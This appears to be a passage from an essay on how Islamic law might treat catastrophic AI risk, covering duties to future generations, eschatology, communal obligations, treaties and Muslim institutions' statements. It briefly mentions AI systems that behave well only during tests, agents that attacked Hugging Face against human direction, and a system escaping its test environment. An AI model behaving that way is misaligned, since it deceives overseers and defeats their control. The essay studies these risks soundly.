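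An AI policy based on these precedents would be strongest where the present generation is about to use up something later people will need. For instance, a government that gave AI systems irrevocable control of its courts and army would leave later citizens no say over either, even if nobody died. This example applies 'Umar's reasoning to a kind of property he never considered.

### Descendants as a reason for mercy

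Furber also tells a story in which the Prophet considers people's possible descendants when deciding whether they should live. After his opponents had treated him harshly, an angel offered to crush the Meccans between two mountains. The Prophet refused, saying he hoped God would bring forth from them people who would worship God alone.

This precedent is the closest to Parfit's argument, because the Prophet gave the worth of people not yet born as a reason to spare their ancestors. But his reason concerns worship, not the amount of happiness in the world, and he could also have acted out of mercy for the Meccans themselves.

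The Meccans' descendants were a reason to spare them, but in Qur'an 71:26–27 Noah asks God to leave no unbeliever alive on earth because they would have only wicked and unbelieving children. A jurist can't reason as either prophet did, since he has no revelation about people's descendants. He can rely on the ordinary ban on killing, which doesn't depend on such forecasts.

### Generations whose existence is uncertain

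Furber raises a practical objection to giving every future generation an equal claim. Nobody knows how many people are still to come. If they greatly outnumber the living, equal claims would force each generation to consume only what it needed to survive.

He replies that the further away a generation is, the less likely it is to exist. The next generation's necessities may outrank this generation's luxuries, but the necessities of a sufficiently distant generation do not, because its existence is too doubtful.

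This advice is sensible for saving water or oil but works badly when the danger is extinction. If the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, humanity has an even chance of lasting about 693 years. If reckless AI companies raised the annual chance to 1 percent, that period would fall to about 69 years. On Furber's reasoning, the companies would have reduced everyone's duties to people living a century from now by making those people less likely to exist. A jurist should therefore estimate how likely a generation is to exist if people take reasonable care, and should not let anyone benefit from doubt they have created themselves.

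Furber also identifies a gap in al-Shatibi's doctrine that jurists should consider consequences. Al-Shatibi's examples mostly involve direct consequences that soon affect particular people, but harm to later generations may be collective, indirect and delayed. Furber wants specialists in legal theory to extend the doctrine, and cites 'Abd al-Majid al-Najjar, who suggests predicting consequences from past cases, forecasts, social science, local custom and the intentions of the person acting. There are no past cases of human extinction, so jurists would have to rely mostly on forecasts.

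### The objection that only God can end the world

A Muslim who accepts all this may still doubt that extinction is a real danger. The objection combines common beliefs about God and the end of time, and runs as follows:

1. God has fixed when the world will end.
2. Revealed texts name events that must happen before then.
3. So human beings can't bring about their own extinction earlier.
4. So nobody has a duty to prevent it.

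Muslims have strong grounds for believing that God has fixed the date of the Hour. According to Qur'an 7:187, only he knows when it will come. But people can believe this without knowing the date or the means he will use. He might have decreed that the world will end a million years from now, or that people will do something catastrophic next year.

The theological schools disagree about how human acts fit into God's decree, a subject that *Kalām, Humans and AI* (2026) reviews in connection with AI. Mu'tazilite theologians held that people produce their own acts. Ash'arites held that God creates the acts and people acquire them, and that acquiring them is enough to make people responsible. Both positions are compatible with human acts being disastrous.

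God's decree doesn't by itself make extinction impossible, because an appointed time of death doesn't prevent a human being from causing that death. The Hanafi theologian al-Nasafi (d. 1142) wrote in his creed that a murdered man dies at his appointed time, and jurists who agreed with him still punished murderers.

### What has to happen before the Hour

The signs of the Hour are a stronger basis for the objection. Muslim.sg's *Dealing with claims of signs of the end of the world* divides them into minor signs, which have appeared since the time of Adam; middle signs, which began with the Prophet Muhammad; and major signs, which belong to the last days. The major signs usually include the appearance of the Dajjal (a great deceiver), the return of Jesus, and the release of Gog and Magog.

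Most of these events require people to be alive. According to a well-known report, the Hour will come upon the worst of people, which implies that someone will still be alive then. A Muslim who takes these texts literally and regards them as certain has good reason to think that humanity won't die out before the major signs.

It is unclear how certain the signs of the Hour are. Theologians have long disagreed about whether reports passed on by a few narrators can establish a point of belief with certainty, although jurists rely on such reports for practical rulings. Some modern interpreters read certain signs figuratively. Even on a literal reading, nobody knows when the major signs will begin or how quickly they will follow one another, so they don't guarantee humanity another thousand years.

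Some popular writers think people might cause one of the signs themselves. Aaj News' *Islamic perspective* suggests that the Smoke, one of the major signs, could come from nuclear weapons, and CPS Global's *The Alarm of Doomsday* (2025) discusses it in a chapter on global warming. These are competing guesses, but they show that someone can believe in the signs and still think human technology may play a part in them. On this view, an AI disaster could be one way the prophecies come true.

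In a more specific report, the Companion Thawban relates that the Prophet said God had promised not to destroy the Muslim community through a general famine, or to let an outside enemy exterminate it, even if people gathered against it from every side. But the report adds that Muslims may destroy one another. A jurist might consider a hostile AI system an outside enemy, although that would be a new interpretation. The promise would then protect the community from extermination by such a system, but it would not protect any particular Muslim from death, and it doesn't mention non-Muslims.

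### From impossible to permitted

A jurist who accepts that humanity can't die out before the signs of the Last Hour still has to deal with a catastrophe that leaves survivors. The texts don't specify how many people will be alive when the Dajjal appears, and 82 million survivors would be enough to fulfil the prophecies. Qur'an 2:205 condemns the man who spreads corruption and destroys crops and progeny, even if he doesn't destroy all of them. In a hadith, the Prophet's wife Zaynab asks him whether Muslims could perish while there are righteous people among them, and he answers that they could if wickedness became widespread.

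Ruling out extinction would hardly change the calculation about the one-year delay. If the worst possible catastrophe killed 99 percent of humanity, the break-even reduction in risk would rise only from about 0.00122 to 0.00123 percentage points. The objection therefore weakens Parfit's argument, which depends on nobody surviving, much more than it weakens the ordinary duty to protect life.

The step from "this can't happen" to "nobody has a duty to prevent it" also fails for another reason. In Qur'an 15:9, God promises to guard the revelation, which Muslims take to mean that the Qur'an can't be lost. Yet after many of the men who knew it by heart died in battle, Abu Bakr ordered Zayd ibn Thabit to collect it in writing. 'Uthman later had standard copies made and other copies burned. Furber tells both stories as examples of concern for later generations. They also show Companions working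 to bring about what God had already guaranteed, and Muslims regard their work as the means by which he kept his promise.

Noah did the same. God told him that he would be saved, and also told him to build the ark.

Duties in Islamic law apply to people's actions because people don't control the results. A man who shoots at his neighbour and misses has sinned, even though God had not decreed the neighbour's death that day. Similarly, someone who tried to kill all of humanity with an engineered disease would be guilty even if the texts guaranteed that he would fail. An official who ignored the plot because he trusted the texts would risk the lives of everyone whose survival they don't guarantee.

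When a man wanted to leave his camel loose and trust in God, the Prophet reportedly told him to tie it up and then trust in God. 'Umar's answer at Sargh, that he was fleeing from one decree of God to another, rests on the same idea.

At least one Muslim writer has applied a related argument to AI. Olaniyi, a mechanical engineering graduate writing in an Ahmadi magazine in early 2025, cites the Quran's command not to throw oneself into ruin and its statement that God has shown people the paths of good and evil. He compares AI to the Manhattan Project and concludes that people are free to choose and need regulation. He isn't a jurist, and most other Muslims consider the Ahmadiyya movement outside Islam, so the article has little authority. But his reasoning doesn't depend on Ahmadi doctrine, and it assumes that people can bring ruin on themselves, which the objection denies.

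### Planting a tree as the Hour arrives

In *Al-Adab Al-Mufrad 479*, the Prophet says that if the Hour comes while someone is holding a young plant, he should plant it if he can. The twentieth-century hadith scholar al-Albani graded the report authentic, according to Amrayn's *Al-Adab Al-Mufrad 479*. A shorter version on Hadith Unlocked omits the condition that he be able to plant it.

The tree will never bear fruit or give anyone shade, so the value of planting it can't lie in the result. This is a good reply to someone who says that precautions are useless because the end is near. It doesn't show how much people should sacrifice for a hopeless cause, because planting a sapling takes only a minute and the hadith doesn't require the man to give up anything significant.

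In the next report in the collection, *Al-Adab Al-Mufrad 480*, the Companion 'Abdullah ibn Salam gives a different reason. If a man is planting palm shoots and hears that the Dajjal has appeared, he should still tend them, because people will go on living afterwards. This advice suits AI risk better, because someone who becomes convinced that a new AI system marks the end of the world may well be wrong, and other people will need what he was growing.

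### Superintelligence and human distinctiveness

Theologians have said much less about whether humanity will survive AI than about what AI means for the human mind. Abdelnour (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, observes that Muslim responses have concentrated on the mind and proposes turning to the heart. A few writers, however, discuss machines that might replace or rule people.

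*Answering Divine Love* (2023) starts from the angels' question in Qur'an 2:30 of why God would create a being that sheds blood when he already had angels to praise him. It argues that premodern Sunni exegetes answered by pointing to humanity's knowledge and its stewardship of the earth, and that superintelligence would take away both distinctions. If a machine could look after the earth better than people do, stewardship would give a jurist less reason to insist that people remain in charge.

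The article's own answer, which draws on the Andalusian mystic Ibn al-'Arabi (d. 1240), is that people are distinctive because they can respond fully to God's love, partly through their weakness and need. This gives humanity a value that doesn't depend on being the cleverest or most powerful creature. But the argument for human survival is incomplete, because the article allows that a superintelligence already responds to God's love in part and might improve. That leaves open whether machines that responded as fully as people would make people unnecessary. A jurist doesn't need to settle this question, because the ban on killing has never depended on the victim being irreplaceable.

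Assahifa's *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?* treats replacement as an immediate danger, claiming a growing consensus in centres of technology that artificial creatures will soon take humanity's place. That overstates the agreement, since most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed thought the worst outcomes less likely than not. But the article points to a real difference between Islamic and some secular views. Someone who values intelligence wherever it occurs might accept machines as humanity's successors, whereas Ibn Ashur and al-Shatibi wanted the human species itself to continue.

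Chaudhary (2024), in *The Future and the Artificial*, is more concerned with control. He compares AI developers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who made ropes and staffs look like living snakes and so helped a tyrant rule. He doubts that the machines have minds and worries mainly about the people who profit from them. In a good future, he writes, individuals and communities could refuse AI without suffering for it.

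A right to refuse AI systems would preserve some human control even if AI never became superintelligent. It would be much less useful against a catastrophe that spreads, because people in a town that had refused every AI system could still catch an engineered disease from a neighboring town.

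## Who must act, and what Muslim scholars and institutions have said

If preventing an AI catastrophe is a duty, jurists have to decide whose duty it is. Not everyone can test an AI system for dangerous behaviour, and an engineer who can may have no power to stop its release. Jurists classify a task that a community needs but that not everyone can perform as a communal obligation (fard kifaya), which some people must carry out for all.

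### Duties that some people perform for everyone

The standard example is a funeral. When a Muslim dies, somebody has to wash the body, pray over it and bury it. Once a few neighbours have done this, nobody else has to. If nobody does it, everyone who knew of the death and could have helped is at fault.

Most jurists held that such a duty falls on everyone until some people fulfil it. Taj al-Din al-Subki thought it falls only on some people, whom the law does not specify. Al-Shatibi tied it to ability, holding that those who can do the work must do it and the rest must help put them in a position to do it. For example, a man who knows no law need not become a judge, but he should help his town get one.

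The whole duty can also fall on one person. If only one swimmer sees a man drowning, she can't leave the rescue to the community.

In *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*, al-Ghazali counted medicine and arithmetic among the communal obligations. He complained that many towns had only non-Muslim physicians, while students crowded into legal disputation. Those physicians could heal the sick, but he thought jurists couldn't accept their testimony when a ruling depended on a medical fact. By analogy, if a foreign laboratory made its AI systems safe, Muslims would have less harm to prevent, but a council of jurists would still need experts it trusted to check the laboratory's claims. Al-Azhar University may eventually train some of these experts. The Egyptian outlet El Balad reports that a senior UN official has praised the university's decision to open two faculties of AI.

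Al-Razi added that the duty depends on what people have good reason to believe, so a group that thinks others are probably fulfilling it is no longer bound by it. He accepted the awkward result that if every group thought this, nobody would be at fault even though nobody had fulfilled the duty.

With AI, a company could easily leave the tests for biological misuse to a government institute while the institute assumes that the company has run them. Under al-Razi's rule, neither is at fault as long as each had strong grounds for its belief. That excuse ends when they learn that no one ran the tests, so publishing a list of missing tests would put the duty back on everyone able to run them.

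### Researchers, companies and scholars

Classical jurists didn't assign duties about AI, but their rules suggest who would carry the most.

Researchers must act when they know something that others can't find out. An engineer who discovers that a system behaves well only during tests is like the only swimmer near a drowning person. Her employer may have made her promise secrecy. In a well-known report, the Prophet told Muslims to keep the conditions they agree to, except a condition that permits what is forbidden or forbids what is lawful. A jurist could conclude that she must protect the company's trade secrets but can't use her promise to justify hiding a danger to life. She would normally go to the regulator before the newspapers, because publishing the details might help criminals.

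A manager's order wouldn't excuse her either. A commander appointed by the Prophet once lost his temper and ordered his men to light a fire and walk into it. They held back, and the Prophet later said that people owe obedience only in what is right.

The people who run AI companies have the power to stop a release. Another report of the Prophet's words describes passengers who draw lots for the two decks of a ship. Those below have to climb up for water, so they think of boring a hole in their own part of the hull to avoid troubling the others. If the passengers above let them, everyone drowns, but if they stop them, everyone survives. This fits AI regulation better than al-Ghazali's sinking ship, because the passengers only have to prevent a dangerous act and nobody has to die. The people below also mean well and are working on their own property, as a company might claim to be. However,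 everyone on board knows that a hole will sink the ship, while experts still dispute whether a more capable AI system would be comparably dangerous.

The duty of scholars is mostly to understand the danger and give advice. The Prophet told anyone who sees a wrong to change it with his hand, or failing that with his tongue, or failing that with his heart. Many jurists left the use of force to the authorities and gave scholars the duty to speak. Under this division, a citizen who thinks an AI company endangers everyone may campaign against it but may not attack its staff.

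Non-Muslims run most of the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, and jurists disagreed about whether Islamic law's detailed duties apply to non-Muslims. Muslims who deal with these companies still have duties. For example, a Muslim government that invests in one could require independent safety tests as a condition of its investment.

### What a ruler may restrict

A ruler can forbid something that the law normally permits if the public interest requires it. One year, the Prophet told people not to keep meat from the festival sacrifice for more than three days. The next year he lifted the ban and explained that he had wanted the meat to reach hungry people who had come to Medina.

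'Umar wrote to the Companion Hudhayfa, telling him to divorce his Jewish wife, although Qur'an 5:5 allows such marriages. When Hudhayfa asked whether the marriage was forbidden, 'Umar answered that it was not, but that he feared where the practice would lead if other Muslims followed it.

In both stories the act itself remained lawful, and people could examine the reason for restricting it. A government could similarly forbid a company to publish an AI system's files until engineers had repaired a known fault, but it could not make AI research permanently sinful.

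This power is also limited in trade. When prices rose in Medina, people asked the Prophet to fix them. He refused, saying that he hoped to meet God without anyone having a claim of injustice against him. Ibn Taymiyya argued that this refusal covered prices that rise because goods are scarce, and that the authorities may step in when traders hold back what people need. On his reading, officials may intervene only when traders are causing harm. A minister who disliked an AI company's profits couldn't cite safety to force it to sell its system to his friends at a low price.

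Al-Qarafi held that when jurists disagree about a worldly matter, the decision of a ruler or judge settles it in practice. Muslims who thought AI harmless would therefore have to obey a licensing law. The rule is less useful to a government that wants a dangerous system released, because a law that permits a release doesn't order anyone to carry it out, and engineers who considered the system unsafe could still refuse to work on it.

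### Treaties where no one rules

A licence binds only the companies within a government's reach. To restrain the others, governments need treaties.

The most encouraging precedent is a pact made in Mecca before Islam. After a local notable refused to pay a visiting merchant, several clans swore to support anyone who suffered injustice in the city until he got his due. The Prophet had attended the meeting as a young man, and he later said that he would respond if anyone called on him under that pact in the time of Islam. A Muslim government may therefore honour an agreement that non-Muslims began, if its purpose is good. An AI treaty differs in that its parties would have to agree about a danger that some of them doubted, whereas the clans could see the unpaid merchant.

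In the truce of Hudaybiyya in 628, the Prophet accepted terms that some of his Companions found humiliating in return for a promise of ten years of peace with Mecca. The peace lasted about two years, until allies of the Meccans attacked allies of the Muslims. A jurist could cite the truce to defend giving up a profitable AI system for the sake of an agreement, but he should expect someone to break the agreement.

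Under Qur'an 8:58, the Prophet must openly renounce a treaty if he fears treachery from the other party. A government that suspected another of secretly training a banned system therefore couldn't start its own secret programme while claiming to comply. Giving notice might delay it by months, so it would have good reason to insist on inspections from the beginning.

A treaty can also favour countries that already have the technology. In August 2024, Khamenei told Iran's cabinet that powerful states might set up an agency for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that countries which had fallen behind would then need its permission. He wanted Iran to master AI before that happened. This was political advice, not a ruling. But other countries that are behind in AI may share his suspicion, and a treaty that only preserved the present order would give them little reason to sign.

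### The Fiqh Academy's six conditions

The closest thing to an international ruling on AI is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Meeting in Doha in May 2025, the Academy's council held that developing and using AI is permissible by default, subject to six conditions:

- The purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful.
- AI must bring benefit and prevent harm.
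- It must not insult religions or their symbols.
- It must protect information, rights and freedoms.
- It must not threaten individual, societal or national security.
- Its use must be honest, documented and transparent.

Three of the council's conditions could cover a catastrophe, although the council did not mention catastrophe, extinction or loss of control and did not name the five purposes. For example, an AI system that helped someone start an epidemic would have an unlawful outcome, cause harm and threaten security, whatever its developer had intended.

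The council did not specify how likely a threat must be or who must prove it. If developers had to show that a system posed no threat at all, almost no powerful system would be permitted. A default of permissibility suggests instead that a system is permitted until an objector proves the threat. That rule suits low-risk software, such as a spelling checker, better than a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible. The Academy's 1995 resolution on blocking the means doesn't settle the matter either.

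The council recommended more symposiums on AI and a study of whether AI should have legal personality. That study could matter for catastrophic risk, because if the law held an AI system liable for its own acts, the people who released it might escape liability, and ordering the system to pay blood money would not deter it.

### Al-Azhar's warnings about humanity

Ahmed al-Tayeb, the Grand Imam of al-Azhar, warned a media conference in Dubai in May 2025 that without ethical frameworks and professional safeguards, AI could become a force that threatens humanity itself. The Muslim Council of Elders' *The Grand Imam unveils a forthcoming global document on AI ethics* (2025) reports the speech, which was mostly about Arab media, Gaza and Islamophobia and mentioned this danger only briefly. He also said that he and Pope Francis had begun a joint document on AI ethics before the pope died. The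 National Catholic Register's *Will There Be a Joint Catholic–Muslim Document on AI?* reports that, according to the council's secretary-general, Francis had been ready to sign it.

In June 2026 al-Tayeb explained the danger to Amina Mohammed, the UN's deputy secretary-general, who was at al-Azhar for the launch of a UN initiative on AI. According to the Muslim Council of Elders' summary (2026), he feared that people would think less for themselves, and that a few people who controlled the technology would decide the fate of nations. In the Arabic text in El Balad, he said more strongly that AI without moral limits could empty minds of their function and weaken human beings, and that this threatens the future of all humanity. Anadolu Agency quotes the same words.

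Al-Tayeb described something close to a gradual loss of human power. Nobody dies in his account, and the people in control are human. He gave moral reasons, chiefly human dignity and the values of revealed religion, and cited no legal maxim. A jurist who wanted a legal basis could use the protection of intellect, since Ibn Ashur thought that disorder in the minds of a whole community was devastating. The speech gives much less support to a ruling about extinction.

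He also said he trusted that God would not abandon the world to people who tamper with religious and moral values, but he still offered al-Azhar's help to any international effort to keep AI in the service of humanity. In October 2026 the Muslim Council of Elders, which he chairs, called for religious leaders to have a larger part in shaping global policy on such challenges, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported.

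### Keeping the final decision human

The Mecca-based Muslim World League has proposed a more specific rule. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, its secretary-general, Mohammed al-Issa, told a 2026 conference in Fez, Morocco, that a human being must make the final decision wherever the consequences are fateful. He also called for strict limits on AI in sensitive and dangerous fields, and for companies to be transparent and accountable.

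Al-Issa's rule that people keep the final decision would be useful for a nuclear arsenal or a power grid, but his reason for it is less convincing. He argued that a machine has no consciousness or will and depends on the will of whoever feeds it, so the future of civilization depends on people and not on AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need consciousness to act against human direction, and nobody at OpenAI had wanted the attack. The rule doesn't need his premise, because people have more reason to keep the final decision if machines can act in ways nobody chose. But it has to include physical and technical barriers that prevent a system from bypassing the approval step.

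In the conference's final statement, which Okaz also reported, the participants called AI a major opportunity for human progress. They wanted mechanisms to detect, warn of and respond to cyber attacks, disinformation and hate speech. They did not mention extinction or loss of control, though a warning system for cyber attacks could help with a catastrophic attack.

The League returned to the subject at a UN event in New York in September 2026. Arab News' *Muslim World League hosts New York event on ‘AI for all’* reports that the participants recommended that a committee of religious leaders, experts and technology companies draft an international code of ethics for AI. They focused on AI-generated content that encourages hatred and violence. Such a committee could take up catastrophic risk later, but governments would still need to enforce the code.

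### Opportunity and present harms

Other scholars have put more weight on what Muslims might lose by staying out of AI. Mohamed Mokhtar Gomaa, a former Egyptian minister and a member of al-Azhar's Islamic Research Academy, told the Fez conference that Muslims should neither reject new technology outright nor merely watch others make it. The Egyptian site Masrawy reported that he called AI a necessity of the age, using the Arabic word *darura*. Jurists use this term for an emergency, but he seems to have meant it in the everyday sense of something people can't do without. He also quoted Qur'an 5:32, which likens killing one person to killing all mankind, to argue for peaceful coexistence. He did not apply the verse to deaths from AI, although his claim that it protects every human life would support doing so.

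Abdallah Bin Bayyah, who chairs the UAE's fatwa council, told an interfaith meeting in Japan in July 2024 that in AI "interests, harms, and benefits are mixed" (Holy See Press Office, 2024). He called for collective effort to make AI products morally sound, but didn't say which harms he had in mind or how to weigh them against the benefits.

Fatwa bodies have a natural interest in how AI affects fatwas. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta's *Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference* describes a meeting, with delegations from more than 80 countries, on training competent muftis in the age of AI. Ata's *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?* reports that Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, declared it impermissible to rely solely on AI to interpret the Quran. Dar Al-Ifta's *Senior Advisor to Egypt's Grand Mufti Urges Ethical AI and Religious Values* describes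 an adviser's broader appeal for strong ethical frameworks at a summit in Brazil. CSIS's *Chat GPMufti* reports that leading Shia clerics in Iran have welcomed AI as an aid to issuing fatwas, and that the seminary at Qom has entered a partnership to develop it. These sources don't establish what a Shia authority would say about catastrophe, so a believer who follows a living Shia jurist would have to ask him.

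A study published by IslamOnline in September 2026 focuses on privacy, discrimination and cyber security. MuslimMatters' *When The Shaykh Never Spoke* (2026) covers another present harm, fake videos in which a trusted scholar seems to give a ruling he never gave. Such videos could also make a disaster worse. In 2020 millions of Muslims stayed away from Friday prayer because scholars told them to, and in an engineered epidemic a convincing fake could persuade people to return despite the danger.

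### Chaudhary's right to refuse

Few writings discuss both extinction warnings and the purposes of Islamic law, so a jurist who wanted to connect them would have little earlier work to build on. AbuTaleb and colleagues draw on the purposes but not the warnings. Olaniyi warns of ruin, but bases the argument on verses of the Quran rather than the purposes. *Humility or Hubris* (2026), a Canadian Muslim Journal editorial on the AI race filed under the names of Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, appeals in its summary to humility and accountability.

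In his 2024 essay, Chaudhary argues that predictions about superintelligence, whether enthusiastic or fearful, distract people from what AI is already doing to society. He thinks that even asking what a good future with AI would look like partly concedes that AI is inevitable. He quotes the slogan "Accelerate or Die" and objects that it treats humanity as a hostage negotiating its surrender.

Chaudhary's main image for misplaced reverence is the golden calf. In the Quran's account, while Moses was away, al-Samiri persuaded the people to melt down their gold and make an idol, which they worshipped because it seemed to low. Chaudhary compares the gold to the books, art and ideas that companies use to train AI systems. The comparison explains his fear, but a jurist cannot use it to estimate a danger, because the calf itself hurt no one.

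He defends a right to refuse AI "at individual and collective levels", but he doesn't derive it from the purposes or the maxims. The rules on communal obligation and the ruler's powers could give the collective right a legal form. A town council might refuse AI in its schools, for example, or a parliament might forbid it in the courts. Someone would still have to maintain those schools and courts without AI, and that would become a communal obligation.

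Chaudhary's remedy of opting out gives no protection against a danger that spreads, so it is adequate only if his scepticism about superintelligence is justified. *Answering Divine Love* assumes that superintelligence is coming but doesn't discuss whether anyone should forbid it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, the American organization that published Chaudhary's essay, later called for a much stricter measure, a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It released this public call on 22 October 2025, as reported in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Under the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The introduction lists human extinction among the concerns.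 One count put the signatures at 71,390.

Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names two evangelical leaders and an adviser to the pope among the signatories, but no Muslim religious leader. He listed only the best-known names, so Muslim scholars may also have signed.

A Muslim jurist who wanted to sign would have to explain why he started from prohibition when the Fiqh Academy started from permission. He could treat the ban as a ruler's temporary restriction, because the signatories have said what would end it. He might have more trouble with public support, since jurists don't consider something beneficial just because people want it. Qur'an 42:38, which praises believers who conduct their affairs by consultation, offers a better argument, because everyone would share the risk. The institute's poll can't replace that consultation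 because it surveyed only Americans, 64 percent of whom wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement on safety.

The table compares the positions whose reasoning is clearest.

| Who | Danger to humanity | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| International Islamic Fiqh Academy, 2025 | Not mentioned, but AI must not threaten security | Default permissibility, benefit and harm |
| Grand Imam of al-Azhar, 2025 and 2026 | Weakened minds and control by a few | Dignity and religious values |
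| Head of the Muslim World League, 2026 | Not mentioned, but dangerous uses need strict limits | Shared human values |
| Chaudhary, 2024 | Doubts claims about superintelligence and fears tyranny | Stories from the Quran |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Extinction and loss of control | No religious ground |

### What Muslim governments have agreed to

Some Muslim-majority states have acknowledged catastrophic risk more plainly than the religious bodies have. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and Indonesia joined the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which governments recognized a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. They gave no religious reason for joining and accepted no binding limits.

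Both Gulf states want to lead in AI. The UAE's AI strategy aims to make the country a world leader by 2031, and its 2024 AI charter lists twelve principles, including human oversight and respect for treaties. These principles are compatible with al-Issa's rule about final decisions, but they don't specify which systems companies may not build.

Saudi Arabia has also tried to shape a common Islamic position. Its data and AI authority wrote the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026) with ICESCO, the Islamic world's counterpart to UNESCO. Fifty-three ICESCO member countries approved the charter in March 2025, and the Fiqh Academy's council reviewed it before ruling on AI two months later. The charter therefore has wider political backing than any fatwa on the subject, but that approval doesn't give anyone the power to inspect data centres. The Saudi authority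 is also responsible for promoting AI in the kingdom, so jurists who rely on the charter are partly relying on an interested party.

A government that signed the Bletchley Declaration and belongs to the Organization of Islamic Cooperation could, for example, ask the Fiqh Academy whether a member state may host the training of an AI system that has repeatedly escaped its test environment. This question is narrower than the one the Academy answered in Doha. To answer it, the Academy's council would have to decide how much evidence its condition on security requires.
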